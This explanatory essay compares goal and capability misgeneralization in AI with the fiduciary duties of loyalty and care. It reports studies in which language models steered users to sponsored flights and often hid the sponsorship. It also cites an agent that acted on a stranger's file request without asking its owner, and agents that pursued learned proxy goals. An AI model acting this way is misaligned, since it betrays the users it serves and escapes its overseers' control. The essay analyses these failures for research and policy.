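# Goal and capability misgeneralization compared with the duties of loyalty and care

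## Two kinds of AI failure and two legal duties

Goal misgeneralization and capability misgeneralization are two ways a trained artificial intelligence (AI) system can fail in situations unlike those of its training. In goal misgeneralization, the system remains skilled but pursues the wrong goal. In capability misgeneralization, it loses the skill. The duty of loyalty and the duty of care are legal obligations of people who act for others. A company director who steers a contract to her own firm breaches the duty of loyalty, and a director who signs a contract without reading it may breach the duty of care. Both pairs seem to separate what someone aims at from how well they pursue it. Whether the resemblance goes any deeper matters when working out why an AI system failed its user, because a missing skill and a wrong goal need different repairs, and carelessness and disloyalty have different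 legal consequences.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning instead of specifying their behavior case by case. They let the system act, score the results with a number called the reward, and adjust the system so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the system turns what it observes into actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) write the reward as a function R: S × A × S → ℝ, which assigns a number to each combination of a state of the environment, an action, and the state that follows.

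No training run covers every situation the system will later meet. The difference between the training situations and the later ones is called a distribution shift, and it can be as ordinary as a new kind of customer. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* why a shift can do damage even if every training score was correct. Suppose two policies both do well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. The scores give no reason to choose one over the other. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency towards some solutions over others, and on chance, such as the model's random starting values.

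A proxy goal is one that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires such a proxy, along with training varied enough to give the system robust skills, since without that variety the system tends to memorise sequences of actions that fail as soon as something changes. They regard both conditions as weak, in the sense that almost any realistic task meets them, though meeting them does not guarantee the failure. Proxies also have an advantage over the intended goal, because they are often simpler to learn or yield reward more often along the way. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which optimises for genetic fitness but has left humans more concerned with food and love than with the number of their descendants.

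*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises this point in a lemma. If the training environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that optimises the different objective in new situations. The lemma shows only that this can happen, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a case where a system in a new setting still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if it can be made to perform the task well with little tuning, such as a better prompt or some further training, relative to the effort of learning the task from scratch. In one example, a simulated agent had learned to visit coloured spheres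 in the right order by following an expert partner. When they gave it a partner that took the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner around the obstacles while its penalties mounted. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, its capabilities misgeneralized, and it got stuck near the top of the map.

Published definitions of goal misgeneralization do not fully agree. Langosco and colleagues apply the term when a system earns little reward yet acts in a goal-directed way. Shah and colleagues also require that the system could have achieved the intended goal, and otherwise class the failure as one of capability. A system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal but could not have achieved the intended one is therefore a case of goal misgeneralization under the first definition and a capability failure under the second.

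The word "goal" can also mislead. Shah and colleagues say that a system pursues a goal when its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, even if it has no inner representation of the goal or desire to reach it.

Specification gaming is a separate problem, in which a system scores well on a flawed reward or instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the underlying fault "goal misspecification" and gives the example of an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but not at finding correct answers. That feedback rewarded the wrong thing, whereas in goal misgeneralization the feedback is correct but the system learns the wrong goal from it.

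Langosco and colleagues suggest that a wrong goal might be more dangerous than a lost skill, because a capable system can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one causes only accidents. The sphere example supports this on a small scale. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1, but the agent that competently followed the wrong partner ended far below zero.

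### Principals, agents and their duties

In an agency relationship, two people agree that one of them, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. This makes the agent a fiduciary, someone who must by law act for another with single-minded loyalty. Trustees and company directors are also fiduciaries.

American agency law comes from state case law and special regimes for brokers, financial advisers and the like, rather than from a single statute. Courts commonly turn to a synthesis of these rules, the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Its general rule on loyalty, section 8.01, requires an agent to "act loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the relationship (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006). The sections that follow forbid an agent to take a material benefit from a third party through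 the position, deal with the principal on behalf of an adverse party, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. Under section 8.06, the same conduct is not a breach if the principal agreed to it after the agent, in good faith, had disclosed the material facts and dealt fairly. For example, a broker may keep a commission from the other side if the client knew about it and agreed.

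The duty is this broad partly because no principal can think of everything. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that without such a duty, users would have to draft long and costly instructions covering every way an agent might act against their interests.

The duty of care concerns the quality of the work. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote section 8.08, which requires agents to show the "care, competence, and diligence normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances". An agent with special skills must meet a higher standard that matches those skills. The test is objective. Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that an agent's conduct must match that of a reasonable agent in the same role, whether or not the agent honestly tried.

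Section 8.09 adds what lawyers often call the duty of obedience. An agent must act only within the authority the principal has given and comply with the principal's lawful instructions. That authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said and done. A devoted and highly skilled agent can still breach this duty by doing something the principal did not authorise.

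Statutes sometimes list the duties separately. Florida's power-of-attorney law has one clause for loyalty, another for conflicts of interest and another for care. The duties are harder to separate in practice. Cheong and colleagues note that scholars disagree about which duties count as fiduciary, that a single act may breach several of them, and that courts tend to analyse a breach under whichever duty best fits the facts.

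None of this makes an AI system an agent in law. Desai and Riedl call it a mistake to equate the two, because agency requires mutual consent and software cannot consent. Cheong and colleagues add that the law presumes one principal and one agent, whereas the company that trains a model, the company that hosts it, the product developer and the user all shape what an AI system does. Calling such a system an "agent" means only that it acts on someone's behalf.

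### The proposed match

In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) wants AI systems to learn from legal materials how to serve people whose instructions are vague, and uses fiduciary duty as the worked example. In Nay's account, fiduciary duty has two primary components. The duty of care "could be interpreted to describe the capability of the AI" to do useful things for humans. The duty of loyalty concerns the AI's "faithful pursuit of human ends", and becomes more pressing as systems grow more capable and act more on their own.

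That suggestion concerns the qualities a good system should have. Nay expressly sets aside whether any given AI behaviour is lawful. Using the suggestion to classify failures takes a further step, likening goal misgeneralization to disloyalty and capability misgeneralization to carelessness.

In a footnote, Nay gives a second version of the match, based on outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means giving the system an objective that expresses what people want, and inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective instead of some goal of its own. The footnote pairs care with outer alignment and loyalty with inner alignment and, like the first version, leaves out obedience. Loyalty means much the same in both versions, because a system that received the right objective and pursues another has failed at inner alignment. The meaning of care changes, because capability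 is a property of the system, while outer alignment is a task for its designers. If care means outer alignment, a careless agent corresponds to a badly written objective, and plain loss of skill has no legal counterpart.

The comparison still has an understandable appeal. The law needs two duties because a trustee who keeps immaculate books may be embezzling, and an honest one may ruin the fund. Langosco and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that a system's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how the environment works, and its goals to its understanding of the reward. The two fields also start from the same difficulty. Nay observes that no contract can provide for every contingency, just as no training can cover every action in every state, and fiduciary duties exist partly to govern conduct in situations the contract doesn't cover.

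Among human agents, self-interest is the main cause of the problems the duty of loyalty addresses. In January 2025, Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue any self-interest, yet they often fail to act in their users' interests. A system with a misgeneralized goal gains nothing by its error. If disloyalty requires an agent to prefer some interest over the principal's, it is unclear whether the law would recognise that error as disloyal.

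### One booking, four possible causes

In a hypothetical case, a company provides an AI travel agent that it trained on users for whom the cheapest fare was best. The system now serves a user who must arrive by 18:00. The user can arrive at 16:00 for £120 or at 21:00 for £80. The system books the £80 fare, and the user arrives three hours late.

In the notation of reinforcement learning, let R be the value of a booking to the user and let R′ be the price with a minus sign in front, so that a lower price gives a higher R′. For the users in training, the fare with the highest R was also the fare with the highest R′. No score could tell the two apart. For the new user, R puts the £120 fare first and R′ puts the £80 fare first. The booking is what a system that maximises R′ would make, but other systems would make it too. There are at least four possible causes:

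1. The system misread the time zone. If it placed the arrival three hours too early, the £80 flight appeared to meet the deadline, and it was cheaper.
2. The system pursues the lowest price. It read the times correctly and could have picked the flight that arrives at 16:00.
3. The provider earns a commission on the £80 fare, and the system favours fares that pay one.
4. The system noted the 18:00 deadline and went ahead with the booking anyway.

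The commission is a realistic possibility. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Wu and others that put a mild hint about sponsorship in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider gives a model and that users do not normally see. Most of the leading language models then recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price of the alternative. Maier and colleagues repeated the test on ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found sponsored recommendations in 46.9% of trials on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure fell to 1.0%.

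A table would have helped those users because the sponsored flight cost more. In the travel case, the commission is on the cheaper fare, so the price arouses no suspicion. The provider's ordinary statistics wouldn't reveal much either. Platforms usually measure whether the traveller booked, and *TourMart* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI travel agents, notes that a message steering someone to a worse, higher-commission option produces the same signal as one that finds them a better option.

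Going ahead despite the deadline also has a real counterpart. Cheong and colleagues describe a documented incident in which an AI agent recognised that it should consult its owner before granting a stranger's request about files, but granted it without asking.

The four causes can overlap. A system that pursues the lowest price might well note the deadline and still book the cheapest fare, and a provider that earns commission on cheap fares has little reason to train that habit out. Any of the causes would produce the same £80 booking, arriving at 21:00, so the booking alone doesn't show which were involved or how the deadline reached the system. The deadline might have been stated plainly in the user's request or taken from a calendar entry that the user never mentioned.

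## Establishing what the agent was asked to do, and for whom

Whether the £80 booking was a failure depends on how, if at all, the deadline reached the travel system. If the user typed "arrive by 18:00", the booking broke an instruction. If the user asked only for a cheap flight and the system had no access to the calendar, it did what the user asked, and the late arrival was bad luck. Both published definitions of goal misgeneralization compare a system's behaviour with an intended goal, so applying either one requires knowing that goal. The legal duties depend on it too, because an agent is careless or disloyal in doing a particular task for a particular person. Lawyers and engineers therefore both have to begin with the mandate, meaning what the principal asked for, read reasonably, including its purpose and limits.

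### Fixing the mandate

Agency law has dealt with incomplete instructions for centuries. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a principal who tells an agent to send a document overnight, spend no more than $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. One carrier charges $95 and the US Postal Service charges $75. If the Postal Service has been unreliable lately, an agent who pays $95 has probably acted reasonably and within their authority, although the principal never chose a carrier. The cheapest option isn't automatically the right one, even when the principal cares about cost. An agent who spends $150 has probably exceeded their authority and would owe the principal the extra $50.

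The example applies the rule that an agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Kolt adds that an agent must sometimes go back to the principal and ask. But a principal who has to answer every question might as well do the job personally.

Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, turn these ideas into a procedure for designing and auditing AI systems whose operators owe fiduciary duties. The designer identifies the context and the principals, works out what is in the principals' best interests, and combines those interests if there are several principals. Only then does the designer turn to loyalty and care. Benthall and Shekman point out that choosing the context and the principals is not a technical task but has to come before the technical ones. Someone diagnosing a failure can follow a similar order in four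 steps:

1. Name the principal. In the travel case this is the user, because the company offers the system as the user's travel agent.
2. State the purpose. The user needs to be somewhere by 18:00, and the flight is a means of getting there.
3. State the limits. These include the deadline, any budget, and any purchase that the system must not make without asking.
4. Record what the principal left open, such as the airline, the airport or the value of arriving earlier than necessary.

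If the user's request stated the deadline and set no budget, only the £120 flight satisfies the mandate. The answer is less clear if the deadline appeared only in the calendar. A user who connected the calendar so that the system could plan trips around it could fairly expect the system to check it, as a human assistant would. A user who connected it for some other reason has not made clear whether the system should check it, and can complain at most that the system didn't ask.

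It helps to write down the mandate before studying what the system did, because after a bad result it is easy to read a limit into an instruction that never contained it. The reward function is poor evidence of the mandate because it is the developer's attempt to put the mandate into numbers and may contain the mistake.

### A bad reward, a learned proxy or an open question

Shah and colleagues distinguish between the ideal objective designers have in mind, the design objective they use to build the system, and the revealed objective that best describes the system's behaviour. Specification gaming comes from a gap between the ideal and design objectives, while goal misgeneralization comes from a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

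In the travel case, a developer who rewarded low prices (R′) would have trained the system to do what it did, and would need to correct the reward. A developer who rewarded value to the user (R) could end up with the same system, because both rewards favoured the same fares in training. That would be goal misgeneralization, and since the reward was already correct, the developer would need to add training cases in which the cheapest flight is the wrong one.

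This scheme assumes that an ideal objective exists for the case. Sometimes it does, even though the training examples fail to convey it. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues that evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had exactly two unknown variables, so the computer in the dialogue always asked for their values before answering. When the expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model still asked questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fitted the goal "ask something before you answer" as well as they fitted the intended one. But the prompt also contained a written instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. One can call the question a mistake because that instruction showed which goal was intended.

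In another experiment, no instruction specified which of two objects the agent should choose. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to navigate mazes to a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem, which matched the old colour but not the old shape, 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). In their coin and cheese tests, the rewarded object was still there, and the agent went elsewhere. Here the yellow line was gone, and nothing in training established whether the gem or the red line was the right choice. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines rather than gems. If the designers wanted yellow objects, choosing the gem would be correct.

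A follow-up experiment shows that the training did little to determine which goal an agent learned. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes 100 agents trained on the yellow line in a simplified maze. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting values and the levels it met. In tests with a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others the gem. The proposed explanation is that the agents detected yellow through different colour channels, since a screen makes yellow by mixing red and green light. Agents that relied on the green channel went for the green line, and those that relied on the red channel went for the gem. If so, agents that seemed to be choosing by shape were following colour. They had learned different goals by chance, and the training task gives no reason to prefer one goal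 to another.

Even when designers have a clear general aim, the cause of a bad answer can remain in dispute. OpenAI fine-tuned its 2022 language model InstructGPT on human preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, its suggestions included picking a quiet part of the shop and switching bar codes. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training included few harmful questions. If so, informative answers would have scored well throughout training, and the model would have kept trying to be informative on a question where that goal was wrong.

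They also give a reason to doubt this account. During training, OpenAI told the people who rated answers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Those raters may well have preferred the shoplifting tips, in which case the feedback was at fault and this was not goal misgeneralization. One of the InstructGPT researchers guessed that the ratings were noisy, with some raters favouring such answers and others marking them down. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. Settling it would require the raters' instructions and scores, since the model's answer looks the same under either explanation.

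### Whose goal counts

So far the travel user has been the only principal. But the trainer, host, developer and user all shape one system, and Cheong and colleagues consider it indeterminate which of them is the principal. An agent that serves one of these parties faithfully can be disloyal to another. A provider also influences the system in a way that no employer can influence a human agent, because training shapes how the system reasons.

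Riedl and Desai give the example of a shopping agent whose user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's only stated limit, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. In a variation, the agent passes over the cheapest seller because another has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values the agent learned in training. Riedl and Desai consider this disloyal too, even though no commission is involved.

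Whether an agent's conduct is loyal depends on whom it acts for. Riedl and Desai discuss a February 2025 document in which OpenAI set out how its models should behave. OpenAI ranked the platform's instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. In one example, it approved of an assistant that declined to discuss a competitor's product and offered to describe its own company's range. That is proper conduct for a seller's assistant, as it would be for a human salesperson. The same refusal from an agent that a platform offers to help people shop would serve the platform at the shopper's expense. A model can therefore obey its developer, exactly as the ranking requires, and still be disloyal to its user.

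*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how models handle such a conflict, using the sponsored-flight experiment that Maier and colleagues later repeated. The researchers tested 23 language models from seven families. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial and worded the prompt as a suggestion that left the decision to the model. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and used details of the user's life to suggest wealth or hardship.

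Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. In a second test, users had already picked an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but when models raised the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average.

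To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the commission. They described the probability of a sponsored recommendation with the formula

P = σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁)

Here c₀ is the price of the ordinary flight, c₁ the price of the sponsored flight, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. σ turns any number into a probability. The constant α measures a model's general leaning towards the sponsored flight, β its sensitivity to the user's extra cost, and γ its sensitivity to the company's commission. Almost all the models had a moderate to strong general leaning towards the sponsored flight. Most also responded to the user's cost, but their response to the commission was less consistent. This pattern looks more like following a hint in the prompt than pursuing the company's revenue. The evidence is limited, because a model that already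 recommends the sponsored flight nearly every time can't recommend it much more often when the commission rises.

Naming the principal in the prompt did not reliably fix the problem. When the researchers told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most became less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, though many still sometimes did. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to recommend it, often doing so in more than 90% of trials.

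Each of these results could occur without a misgeneralized goal. The model that recommended its sponsors did what the booking company suggested. It put someone else's interests ahead of its principal's if the user, rather than the company, was its principal. Wu and colleagues conclude that alignment methods that assume a single principal can fail when a model serves several parties with conflicting interests.

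The rates describe particular models at one point in time, under a particular prompt. When Maier and colleagues retested GPT-4o, it recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, compared with roughly 71% implied by the original results. They think later safety training is the simplest explanation. The test also differs from most advertising that chatbot users now see. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), platforms' own documentation mostly describes clearly labelled advertisements, and those in ChatGPT may appear below the answer. Platforms have a large commercial incentive to go beyond such advertisements. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on August 31, 2026 that ChatGPT advertisements were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

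### Who should owe the duty

One response is to build loyalty into the system. Kolt writes that translating the duty of loyalty for AI agents is, "on some level", the AI alignment problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Someone still has to specify what serving the user means in unforeseen situations. Kolt discusses partial measures, including requiring agents to tell users about possible conflicts of interest and presuming an agent disloyal until it can explain how its actions serve the user.

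Riedl and Desai maintain that loyalty and alignment are different. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Riedl and Desai regard the agent that paid $450 as helpful and free of any apparent harm. Their disagreement with Kolt is partly about what "alignment" means. The $450 purchase is a failure of alignment if the term means alignment with this particular user, but it can pass if the term means meeting the general standards that developers train for. Kolt can therefore equate loyalty with alignment only after someone has specified the principal.

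The law allows one agent to serve several principals, but Cheong and colleagues note that all of them must give informed consent. Benthall and Shekman add that a fiduciary with several beneficiaries must be impartial, so it may give their interests different weights, but not out of favouritism or self-interest. A travel agent could follow this rule when booking for a family whose members want different arrival times. The rule would not excuse a provider that favours flights paying it a commission, because the provider would be acting out of self-interest.

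Another response is to put the duty on the companies, because software has no legal personhood and no assets to pay damages. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose this for the developers and deployers of consumer agents. They doubt that courts will impose the duty under existing agency law, which requires the principal to have direct control over the agent, so they want Congress to legislate.

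The brief's proposal would require companies to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent's decisions, and would bar them from letting the agent steer users towards partners in ways that materially harm users' interests. Companies would need informed consent to use data from the agent's work for anything beyond the user's instructions, and affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions. The brief argues that disclosure alone would be too weak because users often cannot see the options an agent rejected. The duty would apply only when an agent acts with authority a user has delegated, and would start in regulated fields such as healthcare and finance. It would not cover travel at first, although one of the brief's examples is an agent that books an expensive partner hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones.

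*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) reaches a similar position from ethics. A developer that designs an assistant to look as though it acts for the user invites the user's reliance, and so takes on fiduciary obligations whatever the terms of service say. When several companies share control, each owes duties for the part it controls. A company that sets the training objectives owes loyalty in choosing them, while one that controls monitoring and updates owes care and good faith. Lange limits the argument to assistants that people use over an extended period. That could include a general assistant that also books flights, but probably not a website someone visits once.

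Lange's account also applies to proxy goals, because it distinguishes between the signals that developers optimise for. Feedback that tracks the user's benefit creates no conflict. User satisfaction is an imperfect proxy for that benefit, and relying on it is at first a failure of competence, which falls under the duty of care. It can become a failure of loyalty if the developer knows that the proxy is misleading but leaves it in place because correcting it would reduce engagement. Optimising for engagement measures tied to retention or revenue puts the developer in a conflict of interest from the start, even if no user is harmed. Lange compares this to a trustee who invests trust money in a venture she profits from, which is a breach even if the venture succeeds.

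Lange acknowledges critics of earlier proposals to make digital platforms fiduciaries, who worry that such duties would be hard to enforce at scale and that the label could displace stronger regulation. Placing the duty on companies also separates two questions that are easily confused in the travel case: what goal the system pursues and whose interests the company put first. If the system learned to chase low prices and the developer failed to notice, the first concern under Lange's reasoning is the developer's care. With an identical system, the concern would instead be loyalty if the developer knew about the behavior and left it in place because cheap flights paid a commission.

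## Testing behaviour for missing skill and for a different goal

Once the mandate is written down, an investigator can examine what the system did and what it does when conditions change. Shah and colleagues ask whether the system could have done the intended task, and whether its behaviour fits some other goal. Langosco and colleagues ask whether pursuing some reward explains the behaviour better than a routine with no goal. Both groups developed their tests mainly in small simulated worlds. Researchers have since looked for measures that work on language models, and found failures that neither test describes well.

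### Whether the system could have done the task

The definition that Shah and colleagues give can be turned into three steps:

1. Confirm that the system did well in training and does badly in the new setting.
2. Find out whether it is capable of the intended task in the new setting, which means doing the task well after quick tuning.
3. Look for another task that the system's untuned behaviour performs well. It should be a non-trivial task on which the system scores close to the best possible.

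If a system is capable at step 2 but has a different goal at step 3, its goal has misgeneralized. If it isn't capable at step 2, it has a capability failure.

An example close to the travel case shows how the steps work. Shah and colleagues describe a toy assistant that learns to book flights from a user, Alice, by studying her past choices. It describes each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then searches for three weights that reproduce what she chose. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes cost, night flights and above all stops. The assistant happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2. Both sets of weights pick the same flight from the first list in training:

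| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |

They agree on the second list too, because Alice again took the only non-stop flight. But the learned weights favour expensive night flights, so when the assistant is given a new list, it books the flight Alice would like least. Quick tuning is easy to define here because anyone can change the three weights directly. Setting them to −1, −5 and −3 makes the assistant book correctly, which shows that it was already capable but had learned the wrong goal.

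However, this assistant could not take an 18:00 deadline into account, because its input features don't include arrival time. If it booked the £80 flight for a user with a deadline, step 2 would class the error as a capability failure, even if the assistant chose the cheapest fare every time.

The sphere-visiting agent is a less artificial case. In training, it received a reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a penalty for reaching a wrong one. The expert partner sometimes vanished partway through, so the agent learned to follow it, remember the order and carry on alone. Following the partner earned no reward in itself, although a separate training signal pushed the agent to keep track of the partner's position. When its view was upside down, the agent got stuck, and its behaviour fit no other task. When the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent's behaviour fit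 the goal of following the partner almost perfectly. The agent also received its past reward as an input, so it kept making mistakes despite having evidence of them.

The same steps apply to the language model that asked "What's 6?". It handled expressions with one or three unknown variables, and it gave the correct sum once the user had answered its needless question. Its arithmetic was intact, and the goal of always asking something first explains why it asked.

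Step 3 doesn't always give a clear answer. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters on contact. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In 200-step tests, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early, but this one kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected more apples than an agent that pursued only shields would have. Its goal lay somewhere between "prefer shields when there are monsters" and "prefer shields always". An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

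### Whether any goal explains the behaviour

Langosco and colleagues replace the search for a fitting goal with a comparison of probabilities. They borrow a distinction between agents, which pursue some reward, and devices, which follow a fixed routine without pursuing anything. Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the system went through. The probability of that trajectory under each kind of explanation is

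p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first line runs through every candidate reward R. It takes the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ, multiplies it by η_agt(R), the plausibility of R before anyone has seen the behaviour, and adds up the results. The second line does the same for every goal-less routine d. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new setting is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. The formula for working out which reward the system seems to pursue is

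η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

so a reward gains weight to the extent that it makes the observed behaviour likely.

They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid where a policy can move up, down, left or right. Instead of training policies, they constructed paths of four known kinds and checked whether the formulas would sort them correctly. The candidate goals were the squares of the grid, all equally plausible at the start. A device could react only to the type of cell directly ahead of it, such as a wall or an empty square. Both kinds of explanation allowed for some random moves. The results, as negative logarithms, were as follows, with a smaller number meaning a better explanation:

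| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path goes to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the last column follows from the other two:

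P(agent | τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − d))

where a is the agent figure and d the device figure. For the path to the old place, a − d is −15.9. Pursuit of a goal therefore makes the path about 8 million times more probable than a goal-less routine does, and the probability of an agent is almost exactly 1. For the wandering path, a − d is 3, which gives 0.047 rather than the printed 0.0674. The table's rounding can account for this, since a difference of 2.63 would give the printed value.

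The verdict is weaker in the wandering case, where the odds against an agent are only about 14 to 1. That path consists mostly of random moves, and 50 random choices among four directions have a negative log probability of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3. The best explanation without a goal fits the path about as well as pure chance, and it wins only because pursuit of a goal fits slightly worse.

The table also shows why the definition needs its condition about reward. A policy that goes to the goal's old location looks just as much like an agent as one that reaches the moved goal, and only its low reward identifies it as a failure.

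Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to use outside such a grid. Someone has to choose the candidate rewards and their initial plausibility, and the sums quickly become too large to compute in a complex environment. Nobody could list every reward that a commercial travel agent might be pursuing. The comparison is still useful for asking whether a simple routine with no goal would have produced the same behaviour.

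### The coin, the cheese and the keys

In their larger experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on modified video games, changed one feature, and proposed a goal that would explain the agents' behaviour after the change, rather than calculating these probabilities. The games generate new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the right end. Langosco and colleagues counted a run as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin but reached the end, and as a capability failure if it died or got stuck.

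An agent running to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the original researchers also worked out how often an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. Their agent collected the coin slightly more often than that, which suggests that the coin had a small influence on it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not.

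When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. These results show that this kind of agent could readily learn the task. They don't quite show that the failed agent was capable in the sense of step 2, because the researchers trained new agents on the altered levels and did not retune the old one.

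A proxy goal was harder to remove in the cheese maze. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position during training within a region at that corner, which ranged from 1 to 16 cells across. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner had become unreliable. A developer therefore can't assume that a few counterexamples will always remove a proxy.

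In the keys-and-chests game, unlike the two earlier games, the proxy did not agree perfectly with the intended goal during training. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each opening uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and worth seeking. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

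The top right corner of the game screen shows the keys a player already holds, and this agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those. A goal of collecting keys explains why it headed there, but it also mistook the display for keys it could still collect. One episode can thus contain both a wrong goal and a mistake about the world, and fixing one may not fix the other.

### Where the two definitions disagree

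A flight assistant might reliably find the lowest fare but be unable to see arrival times. The two definitions classify this assistant differently, because only Shah and colleagues require a system to be capable of the intended task. The difference matters in practice because training the assistant on users with deadlines won't help until someone gives it the arrival times.

The extra requirement is sensible but hard to check. In the sphere experiment, the intended behaviour was to notice the penalties, abandon the partner and explore until the agent found the right order. Skilful steering doesn't prove that the agent could do this. Shah and colleagues relied on the skills it visibly retained as evidence, but a sceptic could ask to see it succeed after quick retraining.

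The same doubt applies to an agent that was rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. While the agent was still clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned restraint. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization because "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both fitted its early training. But their definition counts a system as capable of a task only if quick tuning is enough to make it perform the task. This agent learned slowly, so one could reasonably say that it didn't yet know how to manage a forest.

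The broader definition doesn't depend on any such judgement, but it has a narrower range. It assumes a reward, and Langosco and colleagues note that systems made up of several agents don't fit it naturally. Shah and colleagues' definition also covers a language model that has learned a task from examples in its prompt.

### Skill that a model has but does not use

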